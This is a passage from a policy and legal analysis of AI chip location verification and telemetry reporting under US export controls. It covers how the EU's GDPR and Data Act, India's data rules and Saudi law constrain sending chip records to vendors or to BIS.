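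Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the chip must be within range of all of them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that such methods can locate a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers. GPS is far more precise but easy to fake, for as little as $200 according to the same paper. GPS signals also often fail to penetrate data center walls, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

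A ping needs only the chip's identity, a signature and a time. The landmark would receive the same information whether the chip was training a model, screening drug molecules or sitting idle.

Some systems use typical network delays to estimate a chip's distance, which gives a tighter range than the physical limit on signal speed alone. IAPS warns that a smuggler could fool such a system with dark fiber, a private cable that avoids the congestion and detours of ordinary networks.

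In a more serious attack, someone extracts the key from a chip in, say, Shenzhen and copies it to a computer in Singapore, which can then answer on the chip's behalf. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes recognizing each chip by physical quirks of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

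### CSET's case for pings, and its reservations

The fullest recent assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organization at Georgetown University. It judges whether physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and several kinds of geolocation are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria.

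That finding may be awkward for Nvidia because Fleet Intelligence, as the user guide describes it, looks a lot like an inventory management tool with attestation added. It could come closer to CSET's preferred method if it also times the chips' replies, but Nvidia would need to publish enough detail for others to judge.

#### What it would cost

CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". It simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what pings and inspections would each cost and how many diverted chips each would detect. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The comparison is strong, but it depends on the range of assumptions in the simulations, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. CSET still wants inspectors to follow up on suspicious pings.

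IAPS's earlier estimate was lower, at less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. Part of the expense is the landmark network, which would need between 39 and 500 servers, according to R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critique that draws on CSET's report.

#### What pings miss

Pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET estimate reported by Voltgrid, so they cannot reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. A chip also has to be running and connected to respond, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method offers limited visibility during shipping and warehousing.

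R Street, a Washington think tank, objects mainly on security grounds. CSET favors putting the signing function in firmware, which can be installed on chips already in use and is more secure than ordinary software. R Street argues that this would open a new communication path into the protected part of the chip, which keeps customers' data safe, and that attackers could also target the landmark servers. The concern about a new path seems overstated if the host agent carries the messages, as Nvidia's agent already does for attestation evidence. But new firmware in the protected area could still contain a flaw, so customers would have reason to want an independent review.

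#### Who would run the system

CSET suggests letting companies choose their own methods at first. BIS could later mandate the best ones or leave the choice open. CSET also wants one body, which could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Without a register of these locations, nobody would know where to start looking for a chip that stops responding, which might be smuggled, broken or switched off.

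CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer, for example, might hesitate to report a valuable customer. The third party could report only chips that appear to be in the wrong place, without sharing routine pings with Nvidia or BIS.

An importing government may still object that BIS chooses the operator, and it would also want to know what the register contains. IAPS suggests that a chip registry might record each buyer's name alongside the chip's identifier and location, which would add class 3 data to a system whose pings need only class 1. The landmarks have to be fairly close to the chips, so some could be inside the importing country, but the register and the reporting server could be anywhere.

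## European Union: limits on transfers and on disclosure to foreign authorities

A neocloud in Frankfurt that sends chip records to the United States has two main EU laws to consider. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, whoever receives it. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits foreign governments' access to non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Neither law requires companies to keep data inside the EU, and neither deals specifically with chips or export controls.

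### When a machine record is personal data

The GDPR's definition of personal data (Article 4(1)) clearly covers a username or email address and normally excludes a chip's temperature. Serial numbers, host names, and codes that the operator has substituted for usernames are harder to classify.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on coded data in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. The case began with the collapse of Banco Popular Español in 2017, according to the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key to the codes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found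 that the SRB should have told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their data.

The Court held that coded data is personal data for a recipient only if the recipient can reasonably identify the person, as Jones Day's *CJEU clarifies scope of personal data in EDPS v SRB decision* (2025) explains. The SRB had the key, so the comments remained personal data for the SRB, and it had to inform people when it collected their comments. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that the GDPR has identical definitions.

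Suppose r.mehta is one of the Frankfurt operator's engineers. The operator replaces the name with "user 4471" in a log, keeps the key and sends the log to Nvidia. The operator still holds personal data, so under Article 13 it must tell Mehta who will receive the data and that it is going to the United States. For Nvidia, the log may not be personal data unless Nvidia can work out who user 4471 is, perhaps by matching the log with Mehta's dashboard account. The case was about the duty to inform people, so it does not settle whether the GDPR's transfer rules apply when the recipient cannot decode the data, and a cautious operator would assume that they do.

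Codes may give less protection against BIS. In its 2016 *Breyer* ruling, which Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB* connects to the new one, the Court treated internet addresses as personal data for a website operator that had legal means of identifying the visitor. BIS may have similar means of getting the key to the codes, because it can demand records from companies that deal in US chips.

The closest precedent for serial numbers is probably the Court's 2023 *Scania* ruling on vehicle identification numbers. Under that ruling, such a number is not personal data in itself but becomes so for anyone who can reasonably link it to an individual. The serial number of a chip in a workstation assigned to one researcher might meet that test, but the number of a chip that serves a succession of companies in a large data center almost never would.

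### Why a duty under US law is not enough

To send personal data abroad, a company needs both a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and a ground for the transfer under Chapter V (Articles 44 to 50). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, applies this "two-step test" to requests from foreign authorities, according to Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR*.

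#### The legal basis

Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR allows a company to process personal data when it has a legal obligation to do so. But Article 6(3) requires that obligation to come from EU or member state law, since otherwise any foreign legislature could authorize the processing of Europeans' data by ordering it. A US license condition therefore does not qualify, even if the operator would lose its chips for breaking it.

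The operator could instead rely on its "legitimate interests" under Article 6(1)(f), which it must weigh against the interests of the people in the records. Its commercial interest in keeping access to chips probably outweighs an administrator's privacy interest in a work email address. But that commercial interest is a much weaker justification for sending BIS a nightly log of what each researcher ran, since a count of chips per customer would usually be enough to apply the US threshold.

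A cloud company usually handles data about its customers' staff as a "processor", meaning that it acts on the customer's behalf. Article 28(3) of the GDPR allows a processor to act only on the customer's documented instructions unless EU or member state law requires otherwise. A neocloud therefore cannot decide by itself to send a customer's job data to BIS.

#### Demands from foreign authorities

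Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a court judgment or administrative decision from outside the EU that requires a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The European Data Protection Board finalized its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) in June 2025. According to Cooley, the guidelines cover direct requests to private entities from many kinds of authority, including banking regulators, tax authorities and national security agencies. A demand from BIS would be this kind of request.

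A mutual legal assistance agreement between the EU and the US has been in force since 2010. It extends to administrative agencies investigating conduct with a view to criminal prosecution, so it could help BIS obtain a suspected smuggler's records. It was not designed for routine reports, such as a monthly list of customers, but a dedicated treaty like the one on payment data from the SWIFT banking network could cover them.

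Article 48 does not forbid every disclosure without a treaty, because it leaves the other transfer grounds in Chapter V available. Nor is it a transfer ground in its own right, as the National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities* (2024) notes. A company answering BIS directly would in practice have to look to Article 49, which lists exceptions for specific situations. Four of them might seem relevant:

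- **Legal claims.** Article 49(1)(e) allows transfers necessary to establish, exercise or defend a claim, including before a regulator. An operator that BIS accuses of diversion could use it to send the emails that it needs for its defense. The GDPR's recitals, which explain the law's purpose, limit this exception to occasional transfers.
- **Important reasons of public interest.** EU or member state law must recognize the interest. An operator could argue that the EU has its own export controls on dual-use goods and therefore shares the US aim. The board's 2018 guidelines on Article 49 reject this kind of argument. A shared aim in the abstract is not enough, and EU or national law must show that it allows transfers for that purpose.
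- **Explicit consent.** One administrator might agree to appear in a report. But regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer, and anyone who consents can withdraw the consent later.
- **Compelling legitimate interests.** This last resort is open only for a transfer that is not repetitive and concerns a limited number of people. The company must also inform its data protection regulator.

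None of the four suits a regular report. Fines for breaking the transfer rules can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

BIS might instead approach a neocloud's American parent, which would then ask its Frankfurt subsidiary for the records. The final guidelines cover this situation, according to 2B Advice's *Article 48 GDPR* (2025). Sending personal data to the parent is itself a transfer, so the subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a transfer ground.

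### The Data Privacy Framework and the chip vendor

A transfer to a vendor is easier to justify than one to BIS. In July 2023 the European Commission decided that US companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework protect personal data adequately. European companies can send data to these members without further transfer safeguards, although they still need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Members certify each year to the US Commerce Department, BIS's parent department, that they follow the framework's principles. A Frankfurt operator can check the department's public list to see whether its vendor has joined and which data the certification covers.

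Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. He argued, among other things, that the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance was not independent. The General Court dismissed the case in September 2025, and Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice in October. The framework remains usable unless the Court of Justice annuls the decision, as it did with two earlier arrangements in 2015 and 2020. An operator would be wise to check the status of the appeal before relying on the framework.

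The alternative is a contract with standard clauses that the Commission has approved under Article 46. The clauses would remain valid if the Court annulled the framework, but the operator would have to assess for itself whether US law undermines them.

The framework does not cover reports sent directly to BIS, because only companies can join. It also does little to stop a member from answering BIS. Members may depart from its principles where necessary to meet law enforcement or national security requirements, or where a US statute or regulation creates a conflicting obligation. If BIS lawfully demanded Mehta's account details from a member vendor, the vendor could normally supply them. A vendor that volunteered them would have to follow the framework's ordinary rules on notice and onward transfer.

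The standard clauses also require the vendor to tell the European company about a government demand if US law allows it, check whether the demand is lawful, challenge it if there are reasonable grounds, and disclose as little as possible.

An operator that sends the data through a vendor still has its own duties, especially if all parties know from the start that the records may reach BIS. Nvidia has publicly linked its new verification requirement to BIS audits, so a privacy notice that mentioned only "maintenance" would be hard to defend. A regulator could also consider the eventual disclosure to BIS when it weighs the operator's legitimate interests.

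### Non-personal data under the Data Act

Most telemetry contains no personal data, so the more important rule for chip identities and machine readings is Article 32 of the Data Act (EUR-Lex). Providers of "data processing services" to customers in the EU must protect the non-personal data they hold there, even if they are headquartered elsewhere.

A neocloud that rents out chips by the hour is such a provider, but a carmaker that runs chips in its own building for its own engineers is not, so Article 32 does not restrict what the carmaker tells BIS. It is less clear whether a neocloud that leases an entire cluster to one customer for several years qualifies, because the definition requires on-demand access to a "shared pool" of computing resources.

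Article 32 restricts disclosure to foreign governments only where it would conflict with another rule of EU or national law. Recital 101 gives examples, including rules on national security, defense, intellectual property and trade secrets. Disclosing a count of chips in Frankfurt would rarely conflict with such a rule, but a log showing that a drug company had tripled its computing power before a clinical trial might reveal a trade secret.

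The same recital mentions contractual promises of confidentiality. A confidentiality clause in a customer's contract could therefore help bring the record under Article 32, as well as expose the provider to a claim for damages.

#### What happens when BIS makes a demand

If BIS orders a cloud provider to hand over such data, and no treaty covers the order, the provider may comply only if US law meets three conditions:

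1. It requires the order to be specific and to set out its reasons and proportionality.
2. It allows a court to review the provider's reasoned objection.
3. It empowers that court to take account of the interests that EU or national law protects.

The provider may ask a designated national authority whether the order meets these conditions. If the provider thinks the order may affect national security or defense, it must ask the authority whether the data concerns those interests. The provider may refuse BIS if the authority does not reply within a month or finds that the conditions are not met. Germany's Data Act regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, treats an opinion on national security or defense as binding, but not an opinion on the three conditions (*International governmental access to data*).

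A provider that complies with a request must send the minimum permissible amount of data. It must also tell the customer beforehand, unless the request serves law enforcement and notice would undermine that work. Under Article 28, every provider must publish a general description of how it prevents unlawful access by foreign governments, which customers can read before they sign a contract.

BIS would probably find Article 32's conditions easier to meet in an investigation than through a license condition. A request for the records of one suspected diversion is specific, unlike a standing duty to report every customer each quarter. Court review of a license condition would also be limited. The Export Control Reform Act, the US law behind the chip rules, exempts BIS's work from the usual statutory review of agency decisions, although companies can still bring constitutional claims and argue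 that BIS exceeded its powers. A subpoena fits Article 32 better because BIS needs a court to enforce it, and the company can object there. But it isn't clear that a US judge could give a German trade secret the weight that the third condition requires.

#### Reports under a vendor contract

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, these rules "do not restrict the exchange of data between enterprises". The Frankfurt neocloud can therefore send temperature and utilization readings to Nvidia under a contract without applying the three conditions. Article 32 covers only data held in the EU, so once the readings are on a server in the United States, it does not protect that copy from a BIS request to Nvidia.

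One objection is that this makes Article 32 easy to avoid. Its first paragraph requires providers to take "all adequate technical, organisational and legal measures, including contracts" to prevent unlawful government access, whether or not an order has arrived. A neocloud that sends a vendor its customers' trade secrets, knowing that BIS will see them, has arguably failed in that duty. Bundesnetzagentur's guidance does not discuss such an arrangement. The objection is weak if the neocloud sends only a temperature reading, but it could be serious if it sends a detailed log.

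Operators might also cite Article 1(6), which exempts "voluntary arrangements" for exchanging data between private and public entities from the whole Data Act. A company that files reports in return for a favorable export status could call the arrangement voluntary, but a regulator may disagree if the company would lose its supply of chips by refusing. Even if the regulator agreed, the customer would still have separate rights in its trade secrets.

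The Data Act restricts some manufacturers too. Under Articles 4(13) and 4(14), a company holding non-personal data from a "connected product" may use it only under a contract with the product's user, and may pass product data to third parties only to fulfill that contract. The definition of a connected product excludes equipment whose main function is to process data for people other than the user, so it probably doesn't cover a neocloud's servers. It might cover the carmaker's own servers, in which case Nvidia would need a contract with the carmaker that allowed it to share the readings with BIS.

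### The Blocking Statute

Article 5 of the EU's Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with the US measures listed in its annex, which concern Cuba and Iran, unless the Commission authorizes them to. The annex does not include the Export Control Reform Act or BIS's chip rules, so the statute does not stop a company from sending chip telemetry. The Commission can add laws to the annex, as it did in 2018 after the United States decided to reimpose sanctions on Iran, but adding the chip rules would be a major political step.

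There is one small overlap, which concerns whom an operator serves rather than what it reports. Iran and Cuba are under US arms embargoes, so the November rule on remote access applies to companies headquartered there. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the Court of Justice held that a European company may have to prove that it did not end a contract to comply with a listed US law. An operator that turns away an Iranian customer because of the chip rules should keep evidence that this was the reason.

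### What pending EU laws would change

The European Commission (2025) proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law, in November 2025. One amendment would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company merely because someone else could identify the person. This change would have made it easier to argue that coded usernames are not personal data in a vendor's hands.

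Member states rejected that change. Their negotiating position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition and adds standards for coding data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position. Parliament's talks had stopped by early December because its largest group, the European People's Party, was split, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. *EDPS v SRB* therefore remains the main guide.

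The package would also consolidate the EU's rules on non-personal data. A marked-up text from Osborne Clarke (2025) still lists "safeguards against unlawful third-party access to non-personal data" among the Data Act's subjects. A 2026 progress report from the Council of the EU described agreement on most of the GDPR provisions but listed the consolidation of data rules among the open issues.

The Cloud and AI Development Act could affect chip telemetry more directly, but only for some customers. The Commission proposed it on June 3, 2026, to expand the EU's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign cloud providers. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on November 18, still describes it as a proposal. Some critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory, and the US government has separately pressed the EU to weaken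 its digital rules.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. If the final criteria for a level ruled out foreign access to operating data, a neocloud that had to report to Nvidia might be unable to sell to a ministry. The procurement rules would not cover private customers. Warso and Irion (2026) argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that the act's design is more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it.

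### How the five record classes fare

The table applies to an EU cloud provider that sends the records regularly. "Conflict" means EU law would probably forbid a report if US rules required it.

| Record class | To a US vendor under a contract | Directly to BIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip identity and location | Passes | Passes, except perhaps for defense sites |
| 2. Machine health and utilization | Passes | Passes if averaged; unsettled if the readings expose one customer's work |
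| 3. Customer identity: companies | Passes unless the customer's identity is confidential | Unsettled if the customer's identity is confidential; otherwise passes |
| 3. Customer identity: named people | Passes with a legal basis and a transfer ground | Conflict |
| 4. Workload logs | Unsettled; usernames need the customer's instructions | Conflict if they contain usernames or trade secrets |
| 5. Content | Conflict unless the customer agrees | Conflict in most cases |

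The conflicts over classes 4 and 5 are hypothetical for now, because no published US rule requires an EU operator to send job logs or content to BIS regularly. Private license conditions could require this, but most EU buyers don't need a license.

A conflict over class 3 is more likely under the rules already in force. The November rule requires operators to trace who owns their customers, and the chain of ownership often ends with an individual. The operator can probably share an owner's name with its American supplier if it has assessed its legitimate interests and uses the framework or the standard clauses. If BIS then asks the operator for the full file, Article 48 prevents BIS from enforcing the request in the EU without a treaty, and Article 49 might allow a one-off disclosure for an investigation but not routine disclosures. The operator could avoid much of this difficulty by reporting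 only the parent company's name and headquarters country.

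## India: transfer powers, local logs and sector rules

India has no general law like Article 32 of the EU's Data Act for non-personal data, so a cloud company in Mumbai can send ordinary machine readings abroad more easily than one in Frankfurt. India's privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (DPDP Act), covers only digital personal data, and its provisions on transfers abroad take effect only in May 2027. Most of the rules that restrict telemetry today come from the authorities that oversee banks, securities firms and government computing. Two racks in the same building can be under different rules because the rules depend on who the customer is.

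### The DPDP Act's timetable

Parliament passed the Act in August 2023, but the government didn't issue the rules or set the starting dates until November 2025. The definitions and the sections creating a regulator, the Data Protection Board, took effect on November 13, 2025, according to the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). Nearly all the provisions that matter for telemetry take effect eighteen months later, on May 13, 2027. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas counts from November 14 and gives the date as May 14.

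According to Verma's *DPDP Dilemma* (2026), companies that manage people's consents for them could start applying to register with the Board on November 13, 2026. Hindustan Times reported that the Board still had no chairperson or members at that point (*Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members*, 2026).

In January 2026 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology proposed bringing several rules into force immediately, including the rule on transfers abroad, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian think tank. That had not happened by September, when Dhumal, in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, criticized lawyers for redrafting contracts as if it had. An order later in 2026 clarified the duty to audit data and the consent rules for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's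 *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

An older regime under the Information Technology Act of 2000 applies until May 2027, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Its 2011 rules limit transfers of "sensitive" personal data, such as passwords, health records and bank details. A username in a job log does not normally count as sensitive, so Indian privacy law currently does little to stop an operator from sending one to a US vendor.

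### What the DPDP Act will require

The Act will be looser than the GDPR on transfers but in one respect stricter about the reasons for using personal data. A company will need the person's consent unless its use is listed in section 7, which has no general equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests". Section 7 covers duties to disclose information to the Indian state, and foreign judgments only when they concern contractual or civil claims, so neither provision covers a BIS license condition.

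An operator could probably send its own engineer's name to a vendor under the employment provision, which also covers protecting the employer from loss or liability. Sending the names of its customers' individual owners is harder, because the operator does not employ them and getting consent from every shareholder in a chain of companies would be impractical. If it relies on consent, its notice must cover disclosures and transfers abroad, according to DSCI's *FAQs on Cross-Border Flow of Data*. The Act does not apply to personal data that Indian law requires someone to publish, which should help with directors' names in the Indian company register but not with the owner of a parent company in Shenzhen.

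The customer will be mainly responsible for most workload logs. The Act puts its duties on the "data fiduciary", the company that decides why and how to process the data. A neocloud is the fiduciary for its own staff and account records, but it usually handles a customer's jobs as a processor acting for that customer. It would therefore need the customer's agreement before sending the logs to anyone else.

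#### Restricting transfers to named countries

Section 16 lets the government restrict transfers of personal data to any country it names. Transfers to all other countries are allowed unless a stricter Indian law applies, and the government had published no list by September 2026. If it named the United States, customer records containing people's names and logs containing usernames could become unlawful to send there, even to Nvidia. A company's name or a count of its chips would be unaffected. The government is unlikely to name the United States while negotiating a trade agreement with Washington.

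Section 16 will not apply when an Indian company processes data about people outside India under a contract with a foreign company. The Act also exempts this data from most other duties. A neocloud in Mumbai could use this exemption for the usernames of a German customer's staff in Germany.

#### Conditions on giving data to a foreign state

Rule 15 applies more directly to compliance telemetry. Under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), personal data may leave India, but the government can set requirements for making it available to a foreign state, its agencies or anyone under its control. The power to list forbidden countries is in section 16, although Dhumal attributes it to rule 15, which concerns who receives the data.

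BIS is an agency of a foreign state. Nvidia is a private company, so rule 15 would probably not cover a report to Nvidia unless the Indian government defined "making available" to include companies that must answer US demands. An auditor certified by BIS would be a harder case, because the Indian government might argue that BIS controls the auditor.

The rule itself contains no requirements. The government can set them by "general or special order", so they could apply to every company or to a single operator. It might require permission before anyone sends BIS a named person's details or a user's job history. It could also approve a limited report, such as the name and country of each customer's parent company, which would give operators a clear answer without an amendment to the Act.

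#### Keeping specified data in India

Rule 13(4) lets the government, on a committee's advice, specify personal data that "significant data fiduciaries" must not transfer outside India. The rule applies only to these companies, which the government chooses by weighing factors such as the amount and sensitivity of their data and the risk to national security. Keeping a local copy would not be enough, because neither the specified data nor "the traffic data pertaining to its flow" could leave the country.

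A large bank is more likely than a neocloud to be given this status. But if the government specified bank customers' records, the bank would have to ensure that its neocloud also kept the related traffic data in India. The rules do not define traffic data, but the Information Technology Act, in a provision on cybersecurity monitoring, uses the term for details such as a communication's origin, destination, time and size. A log showing that job 88213 read 40 gigabytes from the bank's storage at 2 a.m. might therefore qualify, even without a username, while a record that only names the bank as a customer would not.

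#### A possible conflict over keeping logs

Rule 8(3) will require companies to keep personal data, traffic data and other processing logs for at least a year. They must then erase the data and logs unless another law requires longer retention. An illustration in the rules extends this to a cloud provider that hosts a company's customer records. The rule does not require the logs to stay in India.

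If an operator relied on a job log to decide that a customer's work needed no US license, it might have to erase the log after one year under Indian law but keep it for five years under BIS's record-keeping rules.

The answer depends on whether "any other law for the time being in force" includes US law. Indian lawyers would normally read the phrase as meaning Indian law, but the operator could argue that it includes US law, because section 7 of the Act specifies laws in force "in India" and rule 8(3) does not. It would be safer for the operator to write a short assessment, without personal data, when it makes the export decision, and to keep that after the log is deleted.

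### The rules already in force

Four sets of existing rules matter more for an operator today. Dhumal calls the central bank's payment data rule the clearest example of a sector rule that still applies alongside the DPDP Act. Regulators can change these rules by circular or contract, without Parliament, so an operator needs to check the current version.

| Rule | What it covers | Can a copy go abroad? |
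|---|---|---|
| CERT-In directions, 2022 | System logs and customer registration details | Yes, if the operator can still produce the records in India |
| Reserve Bank payment data rule, 2018 | Full details of payments | Generally no, except for brief processing and the foreign part of a payment |
| Securities regulator's cloud framework, 2023 | Data and logs of regulated securities firms | Generally no; there is an exception for foreign investors |
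| Government cloud terms | Data and services under public contracts | Generally no, unless the contract allows it |

#### CERT-In: keep the logs

Directions issued in April 2022 by CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, require data centers, cloud providers and other companies to keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". CERT-In's published answers to questions allow companies to store logs abroad as well, as long as they can produce them within a reasonable time. An operator can therefore send a copy of its logs to a vendor if it keeps one that CERT-In can get.

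The directions also require cloud providers to keep customers' names, addresses, reasons for hiring the service and "ownership pattern" for five years after the customer leaves. An Indian neocloud must therefore already collect much of the information that the November rule on remote access requires it to request. But CERT-In's guidance treats ownership pattern as little more than the customer's legal form and its main managers, so these records could omit a Chinese parent several levels up in the customer's ownership.

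#### The Reserve Bank: payment data stays

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, ordered payment companies in April 2018 to store all data about their payment systems "only in India". It extended this duty to banks in later guidance. A company may process a payment abroad, but it must bring the data back to India and delete it abroad within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is earlier. A foreign regulator may receive payment data only with the Reserve Bank's approval.

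The Reserve Bank has enforced this rule against large American companies. In July 2021 it barred Mastercard from signing up new customers in India for failing to comply, and it lifted the ban in June 2022.

Ordinary telemetry contains no payment data. A diagnostic file might, because the system can save whatever was in memory when a program crashes. An engineer who sends such a file to a vendor in California for help could be sending card transactions with it.

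#### Securities firms: logs stay too

The cloud framework that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) issued in March 2023 requires regulated firms, such as stockbrokers and fund managers, to keep and process their cloud data in India, including logs and other information about the firm "in any form". For investors incorporated abroad, the firm must keep the original data in India, which does not rule out a copy abroad.

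Of the four rules, this one probably covers the most telemetry, because it mentions logs and is not limited to personal data. It would clearly cover a nightly record of a broker's jobs. Whether it covers a chip's temperature is more doubtful, because SEBI's stated purpose is to protect its own access to data and its powers of search and seizure, and a foreign copy of a temperature reading would not interfere with either.

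#### Government data and IndiaAI's chips

Public bodies usually buy cloud services from providers that the electronics ministry has approved, or "empanelled". The ministry's standard terms require the services and data to stay in India. They have also specified that no legal framework outside Indian law should apply to the operation of the service. Read literally, that clause would exclude any provider whose chips remain under US export rules. But the ministry has empanelled Amazon and Microsoft, which are subject to US law, so it evidently does not apply the clause that strictly.

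The IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI program, relies mainly on private companies' chips. It approves cloud companies as suppliers and pays part of the cost when startups, researchers and public bodies rent GPUs from them. Its 2024 invitation to suppliers called for data centers in India. That requirement does not by itself determine whether the chips' machine readings may leave the country, so the operator has to check the data and confidentiality clauses in its supplier agreement and the project's contract.

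### A neocloud in Mumbai

Suppose a neocloud in Mumbai has 150 servers, each with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips. It rents 100 to a bank training a fraud detection model on card payments and 50 to a university team building a speech model with IndiaAI funding. Nvidia requires the neocloud to run its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, on all of them. Exporting the chips to India does not itself require a US license, and neither customer has a Chinese parent, so the telemetry duty comes from Nvidia's terms.

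The health reports from the bank's servers contain no personal data and no payment data, so the neocloud can send them to Nvidia. If the readings count as system logs, the neocloud must also keep them for CERT-In. At one report a minute, that comes to:

1,440 reports a day × 180 days = 259,200 reports per server

This is not much data for a data center to store, and the neocloud can feed the same readings into its own monitoring software.

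The neocloud needs to be more careful with labels and support files. If it has tagged the machines "bank-fraud-model", Nvidia could learn from every report who the customer is and what it is doing. The Reserve Bank's 2023 directions on outsourcing require banks to protect confidential information in their contracts with suppliers, so the bank would have reason to object. A neutral tag such as "pool 3" avoids the problem. The neocloud should also bar staff from sending crash files from these servers abroad until someone has checked them for payment data.

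Many Indian banks also hold securities accounts for their clients, so SEBI regulates that part of their business. If this bank adds share trading records to its model, its compliance department may ask whether utilization readings from its machines are information about a regulated firm. The neocloud could seek SEBI's view or run the securities work on separate servers. Seeking SEBI's view may take longer, but it would help every other operator with the same question.

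The university's servers process no payments, and the speech recordings never enter the telemetry, but the contract may require all operating data to remain in India. If it does, the neocloud should ask the funding agency to accept a written list of the fields that go to Nvidia. If the agency refuses, the neocloud could ask Nvidia to let it keep the readings in local files for an inspector. If both refuse, the neocloud would have made incompatible promises to its supplier and its customer, though no US law would have required it to send the data. It might lose the project or its place in the queue for chips.

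BIS could still ask the neocloud for its export records. The neocloud could normally safely provide invoices, serial numbers and a count of the chips on site for the bank's servers, and for the university's servers if the university's contract allows it. From May 2027, the neocloud would also have to check for orders under rule 15 before giving BIS anything that named a person.

### What the US-India trade texts cover

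In February 2026 the United States and India announced a framework for an interim trade deal. In the Ministry of Commerce and Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), they agreed to significantly increase trade in GPUs and other data center goods, and India agreed to end restrictive import licensing that delays or limits sales of US information technology goods. The statement does not mention data localization or chip telemetry.

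Two of its promises could affect telemetry later. The governments agreed to cooperate on export controls, which could support joint inspections or a shared procedure for BIS requests. They also agreed to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade and to negotiate digital trade rules as part of a broader agreement. American negotiators may argue that data localization is such a practice. According to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026), localization was still under discussion in June 2026, and India was giving priority to its own authority over it.

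The first phase of the broader agreement may not settle the matter, because it focuses mainly on goods, non-tariff barriers, economic security and customs, according to *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (Nandi, 2026). US officials discussed AI in New Delhi in November, but an Indian commerce official described those meetings as separate from the formal negotiations. The agenda also included "regulatory data protection", which in trade talks usually means protection for drug companies' test results and has little to do with cloud records. Formal talks from November 30 to December 2 were still based on the February framework, according to *India, US hold positive, forward-looking discussions on trade pact* (Business Standard, 2026).

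India also wants foreign companies to set up more data centers there, and its 2026–27 budget offers those that set up new ones a tax break until 2047 (Business Standard, 2026). These companies will want to know what they can report to the US government before they install US chips. The Indian government could tell them through an order under rule 15 without waiting for a trade agreement.

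## Saudi Arabia: data export rules and the data embassy proposal

The Saudi AI company Humain needs a US license for its chips and must already report to BIS, whereas most operators in the EU and India get their telemetry demands from vendors. Humain is owned by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026). Humain and Amazon plan to offer up to 50 megawatts of computing capacity in the kingdom by 2028. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce has adopted Humain's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), so Humain must report to the US government on chips that a Saudi ministry uses.

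Personal data can leave Saudi Arabia under certain conditions, though King & Spalding's *International Personal Data Transfers under Saudi Arabia’s Data Protection Law* (2025) describes a lingering perception that it has to stay. Most machine readings are not personal data. Regular reports to BIS are harder to reconcile with Saudi law if they name people or describe what a ministry is doing.

### The Personal Data Protection Law

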